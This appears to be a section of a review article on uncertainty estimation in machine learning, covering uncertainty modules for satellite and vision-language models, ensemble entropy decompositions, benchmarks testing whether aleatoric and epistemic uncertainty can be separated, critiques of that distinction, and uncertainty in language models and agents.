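Kondylatos and colleagues kept the training method and replaced the data with satellite and aerial images. To check whether the resulting scores help with actual predictions, they discarded the images with the highest uncertainty, and the average loss of a separately trained model on the rest generally fell. The exception was a dataset of detailed aerial photographs, where the scores followed the worst error within an image instead of the average over all pixels. A single score doesn't show which part of an image is uncertain, so they also applied the module to each small patch. The resulting maps often marked clouds and snow, but they didn't always match the model's errors.

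Using the modules at a resolution similar to the one they were trained at mattered more than training them with detailed labels. Modules trained with five broad land-cover classes did about as well as those trained with nineteen, and the smaller models did better with five.

A module that takes only the image as input cannot fully judge the uncertainty of a vision-language model, because the difficulty also depends on the class names the user supplies. A photo of a husky is easy to classify if the options are "dog" and "car", but hard if they are "Siberian husky" and "American Eskimo dog". *ViLU* therefore also gives its module the text embeddings of the possible classes. On ImageNet, an image-only module trained on embeddings from the vision-language model CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.787, below the 0.808 of a simple score based on the model's highest class probability. Adding the embedding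 of the predicted class name raised the AUROC to 0.888, and the full method reached 0.895.

The image-only module also transferred poorly. After training on captioned images, it had an average false-positive rate of 89.1% on twelve new datasets, compared with 70.5% for the simple score and the 95% expected from guessing. This module was newly trained and isn't one of those Kirchhof and colleagues released, but the results still show that good image embeddings aren't enough when the difficulty depends on the list of classes.

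Even when it uses text, a fixed uncertainty module can fit the failures of one domain too closely. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* gives the example of a ViLU module that works on photographs of lynxes but assigns high uncertainty to cartoon lynxes whether or not the model classifies them correctly. The paper proposes modelling each class as a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings and updating these distributions with unlabelled images during use. The uncertainty module then receives two extra numbers, which describe how unusual an image is and how evenly it falls between classes. The paper reports better failure prediction than ViLU, but the method needs a stream of images from the new domain, which makes it less simple to use than a module that needs no updates after download.

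*GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the pretrained model unchanged, but it learns the joint distribution of image and text embeddings instead of predicting a loss. One score, for caption-and-image ambiguity, is high when a caption fits many images. Another is high when an image and its predicted label form an unusual pair. In all 16 settings of the paper's retrieval test, Recall@1 fell steadily as the ambiguity score rose. No other score in the comparison showed this pattern in every setting.

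Related designs have appeared outside image classification. In medical image segmentation, *SegWithU* (2026) freezes the main model and trains only an uncertainty module, partly with a ranking loss that compares wrongly and correctly labelled points in a scan. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) introduced ready-made uncertainty modules for the language models Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral. These modules detect false claims in generated text, and they work on prompts outside the training domains. Training them takes more work than training the image modules because someone must first mark the false claims in the model's answers, whereas an image classifier's loss can be computed from the labels already in its dataset.

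## Testing whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated

Separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty requires an estimate of each, whereas the modules from the second study give one number per image. Researchers had proposed several formulas for producing both estimates, but had tested them mostly in small experiments. Mucsányi and colleagues tested them on ImageNet.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

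The formulas start from a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the class probabilities that a model might give for an image. An ensemble is the simplest case, since five separately trained networks give five predictions for the same photo. The information-theoretic decomposition splits the entropy of their average prediction into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement.

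The entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p is 0 bits when a prediction gives one class all the probability and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two classes. The average entropy across the networks is the aleatoric estimate, because a photo is probably unclear if every network's prediction is uncertain. The disagreement between networks, measured as the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, is the epistemic estimate, because networks trained on the same data can still make different predictions for an okapi.

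Suppose two networks classify dogs as beagles or foxhounds. For one dog, the first predicts (0.9, 0.1), which has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the second predicts (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Their average prediction is (0.7, 0.3). The first row of the table shows the result, and the other two rows show more extreme cases.

| Predictions | Total | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Disagreement (epistemic) |
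|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The second row also shows a limitation that Wimmer and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The total can't exceed 1 bit with two classes, so if the aleatoric estimate is 1 bit, the epistemic estimate must be zero, even if the networks have learned little about such photos.

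The Bregman decomposition splits the expected loss against the true labels, rather than the entropy of the model's prediction. It has a third term, bias, which measures the distance between the ensemble's central prediction and the true label probabilities. Those probabilities are unknown when a model is in use, so Mucsányi and colleagues again estimated aleatoric uncertainty with the average entropy.

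### Conditions and design

Call the two estimates u_a and u_e, and the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties U_a and U_e. Mucsányi and colleagues call the estimates disentangled if they meet four conditions:

1. u_a has a low rank correlation with U_e.
2. u_e has a low rank correlation with U_a.
3. u_a has a high rank correlation with U_a.
4. u_e has a high rank correlation with U_e.

A pair has to meet all four conditions, because random numbers would satisfy the first two and a good estimate of total uncertainty, used for both estimates, could satisfy the last two. The definition sets no threshold for "high" or "low".

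True aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can't be observed directly. The benchmark uses annotator disagreement as a substitute for aleatoric uncertainty, as URL did. For epistemic uncertainty, it tests whether an estimate is higher for corrupted images (at the second of five severity levels) than for clean ones, because measuring epistemic uncertainty would require retraining a model on many fresh datasets to see how much its predictions change. This test is an imperfect substitute, since blur and noise can also raise aleatoric uncertainty.

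The study covers nineteen methods and thirteen tasks on ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10. Practical tasks usually need a single number, so the researchers tried up to fourteen ways of reducing a second-order distribution to one number and used the best for each task. On ImageNet, every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50. The researchers ran one method, DUQ, only on CIFAR-10 because it was unstable and needed too much memory on ImageNet.

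### Nearly the same ranking twice

Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution that the formulas can split. For all twelve, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the information-theoretic decomposition had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The Bregman decomposition gave similar results. Adding corrupted images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, barely lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

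Each estimate also worked well on the task intended for the other. The aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimate did notably well at predicting annotator disagreement. A developer who used the epistemic estimate to choose images for labelling would therefore get many ambiguous photos as well as unfamiliar ones.

#### Do the data force the correlation?

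Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and therefore less familiar to a model. To estimate how much correlation this causes, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimates with the annotators' disagreement and kept the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was then at most 0.45, well below 0.78.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Even the best predictors of annotator disagreement reached a correlation of only about 0.46 with it, partly because many images have tied values. An epistemic estimate with a correlation of 0.45 therefore predicts annotator disagreement about as well as the best aleatoric estimates. Label noise may also hide part of the relationship, so the true quantities could have a correlation above 0.45.

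Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the class entropy of an ordinary classifier had a correlation of only 0.15 with the scores of a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image lies from the centres of the known classes in several layers of the network. The detector was the best at finding corrupted images, and its scores were unrelated to annotator disagreement. The researchers suggest that pairing these estimates works because they come from different parts of the network, whereas a decomposition derives both estimates from the same outputs.

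However, the detector had an advantage over the other methods because its final step was a small classifier that the researchers had trained on clean images and images corrupted at the same severity as in the test. At the next severity level, ensembles did better than the detector, and at the two highest levels even the plain classifier did. The pair shows that two useful estimates can be nearly uncorrelated on ImageNet, but only for a kind of unfamiliarity that the developer knew in advance.

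#### Results on the other tasks

On ImageNet, almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with annotator disagreement, so none stood out as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Performance at predicting the classifier's errors was close to saturated, with most methods within 0.014 AUROC of the plain classifier. Two evidential methods, which train a network to output a second-order distribution directly, predicted errors better but classified less accurately.

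On nine of the thirteen measures, the rank correlation between methods' results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less. For annotator disagreement it was 0.08, so a developer can't use CIFAR-10 to choose a method for ImageNet. The results also depended on how the researchers computed the score. The shallow ensemble, whose output heads share one network, was among the best methods at detecting corrupted images, but it only matched the plain classifier when they used the decomposition's own epistemic term.

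### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

If the true uncertainties are correlated, good estimates of them must be correlated too. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024, preprint revised in 2026), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues therefore reject the correlation between estimates as a test. They instead change one kind of uncertainty at a time. In their first experiment, they trained models on 1% to 100% of the data. More data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one unchanged. In the second, they shuffled 0% to 100% of the training labels, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one unchanged.

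In both experiments, the loss of accuracy stands in for the true uncertainty that the researchers are changing. Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is

¼ ( |ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)| ),

where ρ is the ordinary linear correlation and 0 is a perfect score. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the four terms were 0.001, 0.026, 0.947 and 0.015, for a total of about 0.25. The epistemic estimate passed both of its tests. The aleatoric estimate responded correctly to label noise but also changed with the amount of data.

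This result doesn't contradict the benchmark, because De Jong and colleagues compare averages over a whole test set, while Mucsányi and colleagues compare the images within one. If more training data halves the epistemic estimate of every photo, the average falls as it should, but the photos stay in the same order, which may be the order of their aleatoric estimates. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on averages doesn't guarantee success on individual inputs, which a system needs when it must decide what to do with one photo. Their measure also ignores the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that changes very slightly in step with accuracy scores as badly as one that changes a lot.

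Their second objection concerns pretraining. When they fine-tuned an ensemble on CIFAR-10 from shared ImageNet weights, its members hardly disagreed, and the error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. The benchmark's ImageNet models also started from shared weights, which may have made their estimates more alike. But this can't be the full explanation, because the benchmark's CIFAR-10 models were trained from scratch and most had even higher correlations.

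Mucsányi and colleagues responded by repeating part of the experiment with 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates both fell for most methods as the data grew. For the deep ensemble, the average aleatoric estimate dropped from 0.235 to 0.084 and the average epistemic estimate from 0.161 to 0.037. De Jong and colleagues had found that the aleatoric estimate on CIFAR-10 usually rose with more data. The results may differ because de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on the smaller subsets, which could make those models overconfident. In both studies, the aleatoric estimate changed with the size of the training set, although it should have stayed constant.

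### A test with known answers

All these experiments rely on substitutes for the true uncertainties. Mucsányi and a new group of co-authors avoided this by generating the data themselves. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of thirteen real tables of data, such as chemical measurements of wines, and created the target values from known random functions with known noise. They could then compute which functions remained plausible after a model had seen its training data. For squared error, the expected loss of a prediction at a given input is

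noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − average plausible function)².

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the other two make up the epistemic uncertainty. This definition averages over the plausible functions instead of comparing the prediction with the single true function. Under the latter comparison, a model that happened to be right in a region without training data would have zero epistemic uncertainty there. Averaging keeps it high, as it should be when no data support the prediction.

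The group tested 17 methods on 312 tasks. Rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, so the methods tended to miss errors in their own predictions. For example, a model too simple for its data can make wrong predictions with low estimated epistemic uncertainty.

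The true aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the plausible functions had an average correlation of 0.42. By this standard, many estimates were not badly entangled. The correlation was 0.36 for an ensemble of neural networks, slightly lower than for the true values on the same tasks, and 1.00 for NGBoost-NIG, a tree-based method. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as this variance. When compared with the full epistemic uncertainty, the estimates were generally more entangled than the true values, and low entanglement didn't guarantee accurate estimates.

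The new study also casts doubt on detecting unfamiliar inputs as a test of epistemic uncertainty. The researchers trained models on white wines and measured how well the epistemic estimates picked out red ones. The methods' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking by accuracy against the true values, but only because red wines lie far from white ones in the data. When the researchers selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. Ensembles detected red wines best, but other methods estimated the true epistemic uncertainty more accurately.

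These results come from regression on tabular data, and Wizgall and colleagues leave classification for future work. The results weaken the general claim that estimates are always entangled, but they don't overturn the measurements on ImageNet.

### Is the distinction itself sound?

Better estimators would not settle whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated if researchers disagree about what to estimate. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICML 2025) shows that common definitions contradict each other even in very simple cases. Suppose a model has only two possibilities left, that a mushroom species is always poisonous or that it never is. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between these possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many are left. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar mushrooms the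 model has seen.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that more data cannot remove. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric because they are irreducible for that kind of model, and others call them epistemic because a more flexible model would remove them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for the four different quantities researchers use them to describe: a model's uncertainty about its prediction, the part of this uncertainty that more data would remove, the model's actual accuracy, and the randomness in the data. They interpret the entanglement in the 2024 benchmark as estimation error. With limited data, the average entropy can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data.

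A coin example shows how poorly the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can predict what more data will remove. Someone who considers every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 0.5, for a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all possible biases gives an aleatoric estimate of 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits as epistemic. The calculation is correct, but if the coin in fact always lands heads, enough tosses will remove the entire bit, including the 0.72 bits estimated to be aleatoric.

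Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting with a decision and its loss, much as the group did in its benchmark of transferable estimates. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action under the model, and the reducible part is how much this loss is expected to fall after a specified amount of new data from a specified source. They also explain why the disagreement term remains useful for choosing images to label. It can be a bad estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but still a reasonable guide to how much information the next label will give about the model's parameters, which is what matters in active learning.

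The distinction also has defenders. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what remains for someone who knows the exact label probabilities for every input. Measuring an additional feature can reduce it, but doing so changes the input, and so the problem. This answers some of the objections, provided everyone agrees on what the input is. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) more cautiously treats the split as a modelling convention, because the same variation can be aleatoric or epistemic depending on the features and the class of models.

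In their blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), Kirchhof and his co-authors also recommend that researchers keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels, but state exactly what an estimate measures and which task it serves. The formulas are still commonly used. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, teaches the information-theoretic decomposition and a similar one based on the variance of class scores.

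#### Newer attempts at separation

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports successfully separating the two uncertainties in models that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to choose a label. The epistemic estimate comes from the variance of an ensemble, while the model learns the aleatoric estimate separately. The epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions, and the aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement, but only on datasets that recorded such disagreement. This supports Mucsányi and colleagues' suggestion to build each estimate for its own purpose, although doing so requires extra annotation. Puzzlingly, the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, even though ambiguous inputs would normally cause more errors.

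Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be harder to separate in larger models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier findings that epistemic estimates can shrink towards zero as networks grow, leaving total uncertainty almost identical to the aleatoric part. The paper tests for entanglement by checking whether the estimate that theory recommends for a task beats the alternative. For example, the aleatoric estimate should better predict where annotators disagree about an object's outline.

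### Language models

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in conversation. A user may ask a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because the question doesn't determine the answer. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. One could reply, in the spirit of *JUCAL*, that the user's answer creates a new input, so the uncertainty about the original question is still aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this reply and find both readings defensible, since the chatbot could have foreseen at the start that a question would help. Whether the uncertainty counts as reducible then depends on when the chatbot stops asking questions.

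They propose studying instead how to recognise what a user has left unspecified, choose useful follow-up questions, and explain the remaining uncertainty in words. They still think the traditional distinction can help in training language models, especially in selecting training data, and that numerical scores can be useful when another program has to act on the output.

Researchers still apply the older formulas to language models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the entropy decomposition on the reasoning a model writes before its answer, with an approximation that makes the epistemic part feasible to compute. Changdae Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, argue that most work still concerns single questions and answers, while agents now carry out long tasks with tools and users. In such a task, uncertainty can come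 from the user, a tool or the model itself, and it changes with every step. An estimate for the final answer alone would come too late to help the agent decide when to stop and ask.
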